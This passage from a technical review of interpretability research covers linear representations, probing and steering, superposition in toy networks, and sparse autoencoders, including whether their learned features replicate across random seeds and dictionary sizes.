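All of this work relies on some version of the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that models represent concepts as directions. Lee and colleagues counted 11 new papers using the phrase in 2023 and 447 in 2025, many of which assume the hypothesis to justify a linear method. In *What (and Why) is a Linear Representation?*, Victor Veitch (2023) recalls setting out to learn whether the hypothesis was true but soon switching to asking what it meant. People were using "linear" to mean that differences between word vectors were parallel, that a linear probe worked, or that steering worked, and it was not obvious why a representation that was linear in one sense should be linear in the others.

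Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, connected the three. They start from how a language model chooses its next word. The model turns the context x into a vector λ(x), has a vector γ(y) for each possible next word y, and assigns probabilities by

$P(y \mid x) \propto \exp(\lambda(x) \cdot \gamma(y))$

A concept W is something that can vary in the output while other things stay fixed, such as male or female, and pairs of words like "king" and "queen" define it. The concept has a linear representation among the words if every pair differs in the same direction:

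$\gamma(Y_1) - \gamma(Y_0) = a\,\bar{\gamma}_W, \quad a > 0$

Here $Y_0$ and $Y_1$ are the two words in a pair, and $a$ may differ from pair to pair. Contexts such as "He is the" and "She is the" define a direction $\bar{\lambda}_W$ in the same way. Park and colleagues prove that $\bar{\gamma}_W$ works as a probe, because its dot product with a context's vector is proportional to the log-odds of the female word over the male one. They also prove that $\bar{\lambda}_W$ works for steering, because adding it to a context's vector makes the female word more likely without affecting concepts that can vary independently, such as whether the word is English or French.

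The probe and the steering vector are again different objects, and converting one into the other requires a rule for measuring angles. The model's predictions don't determine this rule, because stretching all the word vectors and adjusting the context vectors to compensate leaves every probability unchanged. Park and colleagues choose the rule that makes independently variable concepts perpendicular. In practice they estimate it from the spread of the word vectors, which gives the conversion $\bar{\lambda}_W = \text{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1}\bar{\gamma}_W$. In LLaMA-2 they found directions for gender, translation, and countries and their capitals, and the unrelated directions were close to perpendicular. But Lee and colleagues cite later work showing that random vectors in so many dimensions are nearly perpendicular anyway, so this last result is weaker than it looks.

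People often use the proofs to support claims they don't cover. The proofs apply only to the last layer, but Lee and colleagues find that probes and steering usually work best in the middle layers. Nobody has explained why. The proofs also require the concept to correspond to pairs of single tokens. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) gives truthfulness as an example of a concept that doesn't, and truthfulness is the kind of concept that matters for safety.

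### What a probe can and cannot show

A probe that predicts a concept accurately shows that the information is available in the layer, provided the probe hasn't learned the task by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested for this by giving each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, so that "dog" might always count as a verb. A probe can get these labels right only by memorizing them. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the random one:

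| Probe on the language model ELMo | Real parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The network's high score is therefore weak evidence about ELMo, and even the linear probe memorized a good deal. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions whether random labels isolate the probe's contribution, after a method that had looked selective on other tests scored 74.5% on them. Researchers still use control tasks, adapted to the shortcut they want to rule out. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) shuffles labels among states at the same position in a chain of reasoning, to check whether its probes have only learned that earlier positions succeed more often. All 50 probes beat this control.

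A selective probe still doesn't show that the model uses the information. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, trained a probe on BERT's activations, removed the direction it had found, trained another on what remained, and continued until no linear probe did better than guessing the commonest label. They then checked how well BERT could still predict words, and compared this with removing the same number of random directions:

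| Property | Probe accuracy | Word prediction before | After removing the property | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 types) | 92.3% | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entities | 93.5% | 94.0% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |

A probe could easily detect phrase starts in BERT's activations, but removing this information did not make BERT worse at predicting words. Across six properties, probe accuracy had almost no relation to how much removing the property reduced BERT's accuracy. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may have used the phrase information in an earlier layer. When they repeated the test with the target word hidden, as in BERT's training, removing the phrase-start information lowered accuracy by 0.8 percentage points. A negative result of this kind therefore applies only to the layer and task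 tested.

The choice of labels can also hide information that a model represents. Lee and colleagues describe a model trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white piece reached only 62–75% accuracy, which could have been taken as evidence that the model represented the board nonlinearly. When researchers relabeled the pieces as "mine" and "yours" from the point of view of the player to move, accuracy rose to 99%.

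### What steering adds

If steering along a direction changes the output, the output depends on the activations along that direction, at least when someone alters them. Joshi and colleagues warn that steering's effect on refusal in the prompts tested may not hold for new attempts to get around the model's safeguards. They also cite a 2024 study by Tan and colleagues in which directions that worked well as probes failed to steer the model reliably.

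A direction found with the Jacobian lens can be readable throughout but matter only for some tasks. The Anthropic team gave Claude passages in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" along the lens directions. Claude then named the language as French and, when asked for a famous author in that language, named Victor Hugo. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish, although "Spanish" had been just as readable during that task, so it must have been using information about the language from elsewhere in its activations.

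Even a successful intervention can mislead. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that copying activations along a direction from one run to another can change the output through a pathway that is normally dormant. Suppose one coordinate is 2 for French and 0 for English but has no effect on later layers, while a second coordinate affects the output but is 0 for both languages. Copying the French activations along the diagonal direction (1, 1) into the English run changes the English activations from (0, 0) to (1, 1), so the second coordinate now alters the output. The experiment seems to have found the model's French direction, although neither coordinate accounts for how the model handles French.

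A small part of a direction can also affect the model's answers more than the rest of it does. For 90 prompts with an unstated intermediate step, the Anthropic team computed a difference of averages for the intermediate concept and split this vector in two. The part made up of Jacobian lens directions accounted for about 10–15% of the vector's variance, but swapping it changed the answer as intended on 61% of prompts. Swapping the much larger remainder did so on 28%, and on only 6% when the team held the lens readings fixed.

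### Concepts that do not fit on a line

The days of the week, as studied by Engels and colleagues, are the best-known exception to the idea that each concept has one direction. If the seven days lie evenly around a circle, a single direction captures only their positions along a line. Tuesday and Sunday, for example, have the same position along the direction that points to Monday. Steering along that direction also moves activations off the circle instead of to the next day. Two directions together capture the circle, so Yao and colleagues regard it as compatible with a linear representation that has more than one dimension. But the circle contradicts the stronger claim that every concept has a single direction, as do the spirals and concentric shapes in Lee and colleagues' survey.

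Another difficulty is that a direction for "clever" would show that the concept was present but not whom it described. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, note that a model that merely added up the vectors for "cats", "chase" and "dogs" would represent "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" identically. They found that activations in seven language models fit a scheme that combines each word with its role before adding. By editing the role, they could make a model treat "the clever doctor helped the lawyer" as though the lawyer were the clever one.

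### What directions kept and gave up

A neuron is the direction with a weight of 1 on one hidden unit and 0 on all the others, so the move from neurons to directions discarded nothing in principle. Earlier findings about a neuron's activations remain true, but they are harder to carry over in practice because most work on directions takes place in the residual stream, where hidden MLP units are not axes. Many units add to the stream along the same direction, so a measurement along it does not recover any one unit's activation.

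The field gave up having a finite list of units. Zhou and colleagues could check all 256 neurons in a layer before and after retraining and report how many had kept their labels, but no one can do that for every direction. Researchers also could no longer make claims about parts that exist whether or not anyone is studying them. The weights of a labelled direction depend on the examples, the layer and the fitting method, so two teams that each report a "deception direction" may have measured different things. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026) make the related observation that the Jacobian lens's directions run through the same units that carry everything else, rather than through a dedicated population.

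The greatest loss was the ability to discover unexpected concepts, because researchers can collect labeled examples only of concepts they have already thought of. Olah and colleagues, by contrast, came across high-low frequency detectors by looking at neurons one after another. The Jacobian lens recovers some of this ability because it has a direction for each token in the vocabulary, and researchers can see which readings are strong. However, it is limited to concepts that a single token can express. In Qwen, whose vocabulary includes whole Chinese phrases, Nanda's team unexpectedly found strong readings for tokens meaning "what does it mean" on ambiguous sentences, and suppressing them seemed to make the model worse at working out the context.

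## Theory and toy models: the case that neurons are the wrong unit

Probes and steering can locate a concept along a direction, but they don't explain why a network would put it there instead of giving it its own neuron. The nonlinear function in an MLP layer favors aligning concepts with individual neurons, yet researchers kept finding neurons like the one that responds to both cats and cars. According to the superposition hypothesis, such neurons arise because a network has more concepts to represent than neurons. A layer of n neurons has only n perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with n, so the network can fit the extra concepts by giving each concept a nearly perpendicular direction. Each active concept then also registers slightly along the directions of others, an effect called interference. This does little harm if most concepts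 are absent from most inputs, because overlapping concepts then rarely occur together.

Parts of the idea are old. According to Arora and colleagues, the view that concepts need not line up with neurons goes back to Paul Smolensky in 1986. In 1996 the neuroscientists Bruno Olshausen and David Field described patches of photographs as sums of a few patterns from a large set, a method called sparse coding. The learned patterns resembled those that cells in the visual cortex respond to. In 2018 a different group, Sanjeev Arora and colleagues, proposed that the vector for a word with several meanings, such as "tie", is a weighted sum of one vector per meaning.

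### Three concepts in two dimensions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, tested the hypothesis on networks so small that the right answer is known. The input x is a list of n numbers, one for each concept. Each number is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into m numbers, where m is smaller than n, and then tries to rebuild it:

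$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \text{ReLU}(W^T h + b) = \text{ReLU}(W^T W x + b)$

ReLU turns negative values into zero, and b is a list of constants called biases. Column i of the matrix W is the direction for concept i. Each entry of $W^T W$ is the dot product of two of these directions, which determines how much one concept affects the output for another. Training reduces the squared error, weighted by each concept's importance.

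Suppose there are three equally important concepts and two dimensions. The network could give two concepts a dimension each and drop the third, or it could store all three at 120 degrees to one another:

$W_1 = (1, 0), \quad W_2 = (-\tfrac{1}{2}, \tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}), \quad W_3 = (-\tfrac{1}{2}, -\tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2})$

Each direction has a dot product of 1 with itself and −½ with the other two. If the biases are zero, the output for the first concept is

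$x'_1 = \text{ReLU}\left(x_1 - \tfrac{1}{2}(x_2 + x_3)\right)$

and the other two work the same way. To keep the arithmetic simple, let every active concept have the value 1, and let each be active independently with probability 0.1.

| Active concepts | Their outputs | Outputs for the rest | Squared error | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0 | 0 | 0.729 |
| One | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.243 |
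| Two | ½ each | 0 | 0.5 | 0.027 |
| Three | 0 each | – | 3 | 0.001 |

The network recovers a single active concept exactly, but when two are active it recovers each at half strength. Exactly two are active with probability 0.027, which gives an error of 0.5, and all three with probability 0.001, which gives an error of 3. The expected error is therefore 0.027 × 0.5 + 0.001 × 3 = 0.0165. If the network stores only two concepts, it makes an error of 1 whenever the third is active, so the expected error is 0.1. A bias equal to the missing concept's average value would lower that only to 0.09.

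The result depends on ReLU. Without it, one active concept would produce the outputs (1, −½, −½), and the triangle's expected error would rise to 0.165, which is worse than dropping a concept. Elhage and colleagues point out that a purely linear network never gains by storing more concepts than it has dimensions.

The result also depends on sparsity. If each concept is active with probability p, the triangle's expected error is

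$3p^2(1-p) \times \tfrac{1}{2} + p^3 \times 3 = 1.5p^2 + 1.5p^3$

and dropping a concept costs p. The two are equal when $1.5p^2 + 1.5p - 1 = 0$, which gives p ≈ 0.46. There is also an intermediate arrangement, in which one concept has its own dimension and the other two point in opposite directions along the second. Those two cancel when both are active, so the expected error is $2p^2$.

| p | Drop one concept | One opposite pair | Triangle |
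|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.0165 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.32 | 0.336 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.72 | 0.864 |

As p falls, the best of these three arrangements switches abruptly, first at ½ and again at ⅓. The trained networks behaved similarly. With five concepts of unequal importance in two dimensions, Elhage and colleagues found that the network stored only the two most important when all the concepts were common. At 80% sparsity it stored four, arranged as two opposite pairs, and at 90% it stored all five as a pentagon.

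Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI replicated parts of this work. In a comment published with the paper, Tom McGrath of DeepMind exactly solved the case of two concepts in one dimension and found that some of the transitions are smooth. Still, the divide between stored and dropped concepts seems fairly sharp. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) reports that in toy networks with 1,000 concepts, nearly all the directions had a length close to either 1 (stored) or 0 (dropped). Changing weight decay, a training setting that shrinks weights, changed how many concepts the networks stored.

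A layer can hold fewer concepts than its exponential number of nearly perpendicular directions suggests. If each concept is active at a fixed rate, adding concepts means that more are active at once, so interference grows. Elhage and colleagues therefore estimate that capacity grows only in proportion to the number of dimensions, though a layer can hold more concepts per dimension when the concepts are rarer.

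### Other explanations for mixed neurons

The LessWrong post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes polysemanticity, where a neuron responds to several concepts, from superposition, which is one explanation for it. A layer can have polysemantic neurons without superposition. If the two-neuron layer with French along (0.6, 0.8) had a second concept along the perpendicular direction, both neurons would respond to both concepts. But the layer would have no more concepts than dimensions, and rotating the axes would give each concept its own axis.

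Concepts might fail to line up with neurons by chance, or a neuron might represent a single property that people don't recognize. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) consider both possibilities in *Softmax Linear Units* and concede that researchers often treated superposition as the default because it seemed more compelling, despite little evidence for it.

Some polysemantic neurons may also be accidents of training. Adam Jermyn, Evan Hubinger and Nicholas Schiefer gave toy networks enough neurons to avoid polysemanticity and found a way to initialize and train them that produced clean neurons. They concluded that, at least in some limits, clean neurons may not hurt performance. If so, some mixed neurons may result from the solution training happened to find rather than from a shortage of neurons. Cammarata blames architectural problems and weak tools for the mixed neurons in InceptionV1.

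These explanations imply different remedies. Researchers could undo a rotation by finding the right axes and avoid an accident by training differently. But if a layer stores more concepts than it has dimensions, no set of axes will give each concept its own axis.

### Changing the architecture to make neurons readable

*Softmax Linear Units*, which came out a few months before the toy models, describes an attempt to discourage polysemantic neurons in real language models. The researchers replaced the nonlinear function in each MLP layer with

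$\text{SoLU}(x) = x \cdot \text{softmax}(x)$

Softmax converts the layer's values into positive shares that add up to 1, with most of the total going to the largest values. The layer then multiplies each value by its share. This leaves a signal concentrated in one neuron, such as (4, 0, 0, 0), almost unchanged, but shrinks a signal spread evenly over four neurons, such as (1, 1, 1, 1), to (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼). This favors representing each concept in a single neuron.

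On its own, the change made models perform like ordinary models 30–50% smaller. Adding LayerNorm, a step that rescales a layer's output to a standard size, restored the performance. Some of the researchers then rated 60 neurons from each of ten models, spending one or two minutes on each neuron without knowing which model it came from. They counted a neuron as interpretable if one rule explained at least 80% of its strongest activations. The share of interpretable neurons rose from about 35% to about 60% in models with 1 to 40 layers, but only from 33% to 42% in the 64-layer model, a difference of about five neurons.

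The new models also let the researchers understand neurons in early layers, where they had previously made almost no progress. For example, they found separate neurons for the word "die" in German, Dutch and Afrikaans.

However, LayerNorm may have allowed superposition to return. If no single neuron is strongly active, SoLU shrinks the whole signal, and LayerNorm then enlarges it again. Concepts spread over many neurons could survive as small activations that a person inspecting neurons would overlook. To check, one researcher sorted about a thousand examples for a neuron that responds to "left" and "right". After LayerNorm, many more of the weak activations came from unrelated text. The sorting was informal and not blinded.

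Elhage and colleagues called the loss and recovery of performance the first real evidence for superposition, though circumstantial. But they had originally added LayerNorm because they expected it to help training, and that benefit could also explain the recovery. They also lost confidence in their rating method, because a neuron can seem to respond to a single feature at its strongest activations but respond to several at weaker ones.

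### From the toy to a transformer

The toy networks show that superposition can arise in training and reduce errors. Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how much of this applies to real networks. One problem is that the main toy model applies no nonlinear function to its compressed layer. Like the residual stream, that layer has no privileged basis, so its coordinates aren't neurons in the way an MLP layer's are.

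With a ReLU added to the compressed layer, many concepts each had their own neuron. As sparsity increased, more neurons represented several concepts, and both kinds of neuron could exist in the same network. But the added ReLU didn't help the network copy its input, and training produced networks that bypassed it, for instance by using biases to keep the neurons positive, where ReLU changes nothing.

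The researchers therefore gave the network a task that requires ReLU, computing absolute values:

$|x| = \text{ReLU}(x) + \text{ReLU}(-x)$

Computing a concept's absolute value exactly takes two neurons, so 40 neurons can handle 20 concepts. In networks with 40 neurons trained on 100 concepts, each neuron represented one concept when the concepts were common. When the concepts were rare enough, the networks shared neurons among more than 40 of them and still computed useful approximations. Many neurons had a large weight for one concept and smaller weights for others, so their strongest activations appeared to represent a single concept, but their weaker ones did not. Researchers had seen the same pattern in language models, which is some evidence that the toy networks resemble them. However, taking absolute values treats each concept separately, whereas a language model also has to combine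 concepts, such as "Spain" and "capital" to produce "Madrid".

The basic toy model also assumes that concepts occur independently, but in photographs, fur, ears and eyes tend to appear together. When Elhage and colleagues made some concepts occur together, the networks tended to give them perpendicular directions, and merged them when there were too few dimensions. Concepts that never occurred together tended to interfere with each other, which fits a neuron that responds to both cats and cars. Because real concepts don't occur independently, the tidy triangles and pentagons may not appear in real networks.

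Finally, the toy model assumes that a concept's strength scales its direction and that several concepts add up. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single steering vector that makes a language model perform four different tasks at different strengths. Hewitt also trained two vectors that each steer toward their own task, but adding them together steers the model toward an unrelated third task. Because Hewitt searched for these vectors, they show how later layers can respond to unusual activations, not how a model normally stores concepts. But they make it risky to assume that a direction means the same thing at every strength.

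### Compression in the residual stream but not in the neurons

Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, accepts the superposition hypothesis for the residual stream but rejects it for MLP layers. The claim covers only well-trained models near full capacity, because a model with spare capacity doesn't have to compress anything.

Linsefors argues that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference, and that correcting the errors probably isn't worthwhile. If neurons received two concepts at half strength, as in the triangle, and then compressed their own results in the same way, the errors could build up from layer to layer.

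Linsefors also argues that the stream needs compression much more than the MLP layers do. Suppose a model has 32 MLP layers, each with four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Then 128 neurons write to the stream for every dimension it has.

The remaining argument is empirical. VPD, a method from Goodfire for splitting a model's weights into simpler parts, found fewer working parts than neurons in the MLP layers. We would expect more parts than neurons if those layers were in superposition. This evidence depends on VPD finding all the parts, and the method might miss those the model rarely uses.

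Language models seem to store many more facts than they have neurons. Elhage and colleagues mention that models have information about people who presumably come up in fewer than one in a million tokens. This doesn't prove that there is superposition in the MLP layers, because a fact doesn't need a neuron or a direction of its own. *MLPs are Hebbian Memories* (Garcia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for setting an MLP's weights, without training, so that it stores a list of facts. Storing F facts takes a number of weights proportional to F log F, which is the best possible rate. If the stream has 4,096 dimensions, each neuron has 8,192 weights, half reading from the stream and half writing to it. An MLP can therefore hold many more facts than it has neurons, and we can't infer from the number of facts how many concepts its activations represent. Shone and Dunlap found that a model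 usually recalls a fact through several neurons, which generally represent related concepts.

If Linsefors is right, MLP neurons could still be polysemantic for one of the other reasons, but researchers would not need to look for more parts than the layer has neurons.

### Giving up on reading the network directly

Elhage and colleagues wanted a complete list of the concepts a network represents, because such a list could help researchers show that certain harmful mechanisms don't exist. If each concept had its own neuron, the list of neurons would be enough. Under superposition, a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so researchers have to find the concepts some other way.

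One option was to build networks without superposition. In the toy networks, a penalty on the hidden activations removed it but increased the error. Elhage and colleagues expected that removing it from language models with a fixed number of neurons would greatly reduce performance. Another option was to leave the network unchanged and search its activations for the feature directions afterwards, which led to sparse autoencoders.

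Researchers who took this second route gave up the presumption that they could read a network without first training another model. The theory allows for clean neurons, especially for important concepts, so the curve detectors in InceptionV1 could still be exactly what Olah and colleagues said they were. But under the theory such neurons look like special cases, and researchers had reason to expect little from labeling the rest. The experimental support for MLP layers came from SoLU and the smaller toy networks with a ReLU in the hidden layer, because the main toy model has no hidden-layer neurons to interpret.

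## Features learned by a second model, and whether they replicate

Researchers look for the directions that represent concepts in a layer by training a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network with one hidden layer, on the layer's recorded activations, often billions of them. The SAE estimates both which directions the layer uses and how strongly each one is present on a given input. The method relies on only a few concepts being active at a time.

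### How a sparse autoencoder works

The first half of an SAE, the encoder, converts an activation vector x into a list of strengths, one per feature:

$f_i = \text{ReLU}(w_i \cdot (x - b) + c_i)$

Here $w_i$ holds the encoder weights for feature i, b is a constant vector, and $c_i$ is a number that determines how large the reading must be before the feature becomes active. The second half, the decoder, puts these strengths into the weighted sum of directions given earlier:

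$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i d_i$

Training adjusts the weights, constants and directions to reduce the loss

$L = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, an L1 penalty, approximates the number of active features, which changes in jumps and so provides no useful gradient for training. A larger λ means fewer active features and more error. Each direction $d_i$ has length 1. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) point out in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* that without this constraint, training could shrink the penalty to almost nothing by making the activations smaller and the directions longer to compensate.

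Suppose a layer has two neurons, with activations (3, 4) on a French sentence, and the SAE has three features. Let b be zero, λ be 1 and every $c_i$ be −0.5, and let each feature's encoder weights equal its direction.

| Feature | Direction | Reading on (3, 4) | After adding −0.5 | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.6, 0.8) | 5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 2 | (0.8, −0.6) | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 3 | (−1, 0) | −3 | −3.5 | 0 |

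The rebuilt vector is 4.5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.7, 3.6). Its squared error is 0.3² + 0.4² = 0.25 and the penalty is 4.5, so the loss is 4.75. A strength of 5 would rebuild the activations exactly but give a loss of 5, so the penalty pulls strengths below their true values. A dictionary containing only the two neuron axes does worse, because both features have to be active. Its best strengths are 2.5 and 3.5, which give an error of 0.5 and a penalty of 6, for a loss of 6.5. If many sentences produce activations along this line, training will therefore favor the French direction over the neuron axes.

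Newer designs avoid shrinking the strengths. A TopK SAE has no penalty and keeps only the k largest readings for each input. BatchTopK applies that limit to a whole batch of inputs, so some inputs can use more features than others. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each feature and leaves any reading above it unchanged.

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) groups SAEs with two related methods, transcoders and crosscoders. A transcoder uses one layer's activations to predict the next layer's, so its features describe a step of the computation. A crosscoder can take in and reconstruct the activations of many layers at once, which suits concepts that the model represents across several layers.

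### What the first dictionaries contained

The Anthropic team that developed the toy networks and SoLU turned to SAEs after another attempt to change the architecture. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes models trained so that only one neuron could be active at a time. This constraint rules out superposition, but individual neurons still responded to several things.

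They explain why with an example in which a model has a single neuron, either on or off, and sees four equally common contexts, each followed by a different token. If the neuron is on in only one context, the model predicts that token perfectly and otherwise guesses among three, for an average loss of ¾ × ln 3 ≈ 0.82. If the neuron is on in two contexts, the model guesses between two tokens in every case, and the loss is ln 2 ≈ 0.69. A neuron that responds to two contexts therefore gives a lower loss than one that responds to a single context, even without superposition.

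The SAEs were trained on 8 billion activation vectors from a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons, and had between 512 and 131,072 features. Most of the analysis concerns the SAE with 4,096 features. One of its features responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active, and 98% of those on which it is strongly active. Switching the feature off made the model worse at predicting Arabic characters. A search of the neurons would have missed it, because only one neuron had any Arabic among its top 20 examples, and that was a single passage.

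Bricken and colleagues picked this feature because it is easy to check, so they also compared typical features with typical neurons. Adam Jermyn, a coauthor, rated 162 features and neurons without knowing which were which. He saw examples from the whole range of activations, whereas the SoLU raters had focused on the strongest ones. He scored 412 slices of that range, giving credit for a confident and specific explanation that fit both the activations and the effects on the output. Anything that scored above 8 seemed quite interpretable. The median was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, where 0 meant that Jermyn could not form a hypothesis about the neuron.

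An automated test gave a smaller difference in the same direction. Claude used written explanations to identify which tokens a unit makes more likely, and was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, where guessing gives 50%. The human ratings are striking, but they come from one rater, who was also an author, and one very small model. They are good evidence that features were clearer than neurons in that model, but weak evidence about neurons in other models.

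In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2024, first released in 2023), Huben, Cunningham and colleagues arrived at SAEs independently, also because of polysemantic neurons. In 2024 two groups applied the method to much larger models. Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic trained SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet and found that a larger SAE had features for particular chemical elements that a smaller one lacked. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained an SAE with 16 million features on GPT-4.

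By then many researchers hoped that SAEs would give them the complete list of concepts that Elhage and colleagues had wanted. Bricken and colleagues had conjectured that an unlimited dictionary would return an idealized set of true features, although they took no position on whether models are really composed of features. They had some evidence that the same features appear in more than one model. They trained a second transformer from a different random starting point, trained a dictionary on it, and found the closest match to each original feature. The median correlation between a feature's activations and those of its match was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons.

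### Training the same dictionary twice

A list of a network's true parts should not depend on the random numbers from which the SAE starts. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same activations in the same order and changed only the random seed, which sets those starting numbers. An algorithm then paired the features of two SAEs so that the pairs were as similar as possible overall. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder weights and its direction both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of the same partner. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones.)

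In Pythia 160M, a small model, two SAEs with 32,768 features each shared 42% of them, compared with 30% for two SAEs with 131,072 features each in Llama 3 8B. The larger dictionaries shared a smaller proportion of their features, but we would expect a larger proportion if they were approaching a complete list.

The share of features without a counterpart fell slowly as more SAEs were trained. With nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35% of an SAE's features still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Some of these features had good explanations. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while the feature paired with it in another SAE seemed to respond to characters inside longer words. Someone who had trained only that other SAE would have had no reason to suspect that the citation feature existed.

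Paulo and Belrose found that the training objective makes a large difference, with SAEs that use an L1 penalty agreeing much more than TopK SAEs do. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) studied one layer of GPT-2 using dictionaries of 16,384 features. For each feature, they measured the share of other runs that contained a feature in nearly the same direction. They called the feature stable if that share was at least 95% and unstable if it was at most 5%.

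| SAE design | Active features per token | Variance explained | Stable features | Unstable features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

HierarchicalTopK trains one SAE to work at several levels of sparsity. The designs that reconstruct activations best also learn the least reproducible features. Training for longer helps only up to a point, and about 8% of TopK features were still unstable after 10 billion tokens. This figure isn't directly comparable with those of Paulo and Belrose, who used larger dictionaries and required the encoder weights to match as well.

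Unstable features matter less than stable ones. Gerasimov and colleagues removed features of each kind from the rebuilt activations, taking out four times as many unstable ones because those are active less often. Removing stable features still did far more damage to both the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions. Explanations of unstable features mention word fragments 39% of the time, compared with 11% for stable features, whose explanations are more often about phrases.

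An SAE can find the same structure in every run even when its individual features change. Suppose some activations vary within a plane. One run might describe them with the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and another with (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6). The directions differ, but both pairs span the same plane. Gerasimov and colleagues saw this pattern in GPT-2, where the space spanned by one run's unstable features also fits the unstable features of other runs. They reproduced it with artificial data in which 80 true features pointed in general directions and 20 lay in a single plane. The SAEs recovered the 80 in nearly every run, while features from the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

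If a concept has several dimensions, like the circle of weekdays, more than one set of directions will describe it, so we should expect different seeds to produce different sets. Hu, Jiang and colleagues cite the subspaces these concepts occupy as a case where an explanation is stable at a higher level than its individual parts. However, a subspace is much less informative than a feature. The unstable features in GPT-2 spread over roughly 60% of the available dimensions, and we can't infer what any one of them represents from the fact that it lies there.

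Gerasimov and colleagues also offer a remedy. They pooled features from several runs, dropped near-duplicates, kept those that reappeared most often across runs, and briefly trained a new SAE from them. The new SAE reconstructed the activations almost as well as an ordinary one. The method requires training several SAEs first, and they don't claim that a single run can achieve the same result.

### Changing the size of the dictionary

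Researchers also have to choose how many features the SAE will have. With 512 features, Bricken and colleagues found one for base64, a code that writes data as letters, digits and a few symbols. With 4,096, they found three. One responded more to letters and another to digits. The third had no apparent pattern until they decoded its examples and found readable text. They called this division of one feature into several "feature splitting" and did not consider it a serious problem, since a smaller set of features might summarize a larger one.

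Leask and colleagues tested whether an SAE of any size finds "canonical units", a unique and complete list of features that cannot be divided further. They trained eight SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, with between 768 and 98,304 features, and moved features from larger SAEs into smaller ones. If adding a feature reduces the reconstruction error, it carries information that the smaller SAE lacked. If the error rises, the smaller SAE already covered that information. The 1,536-feature SAE had 657 features without a close counterpart in the 768-feature SAE, including one for the phrase "make sure". Small SAEs therefore omit some information as well as summarizing.

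In larger dictionaries, the sparsity penalty can merge concepts that the network represents separately. Suppose a network represents "blue" and "square" along perpendicular directions, each with a strength of 1. Two separate features incur a penalty of 2, while a single "blue square" feature along the diagonal has a strength of √2 and incurs a penalty of about 1.41. With three colors and three shapes, a large dictionary may learn the nine combinations instead of the six basic concepts. The French direction in the earlier example has the same problem. If its two neurons stood for dogs and snow, which often appeared together in that proportion, the penalty would favor the diagonal just as strongly.

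To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the 49,152 directions of an existing one. A feature for Albert Einstein broke down into parts for scientists, famous people, German, and words starting with a capital E, among others. Given descriptions of a feature's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time. The parts explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so the decomposition is partial, but it shows that many features in a large dictionary can be divided.

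Sparsity can also leave gaps in a feature that looks clear, which Chanin and colleagues called feature absorption in 2024. Paulo and Belrose give the example of an SAE with one feature for words that start with L and another for "lion". Because "lion" already implies the letter, the SAE can use one fewer active feature by keeping the general one off for that word. The general feature's top examples would still fit its label, so researchers would notice the gap only if they checked other words that should activate it.

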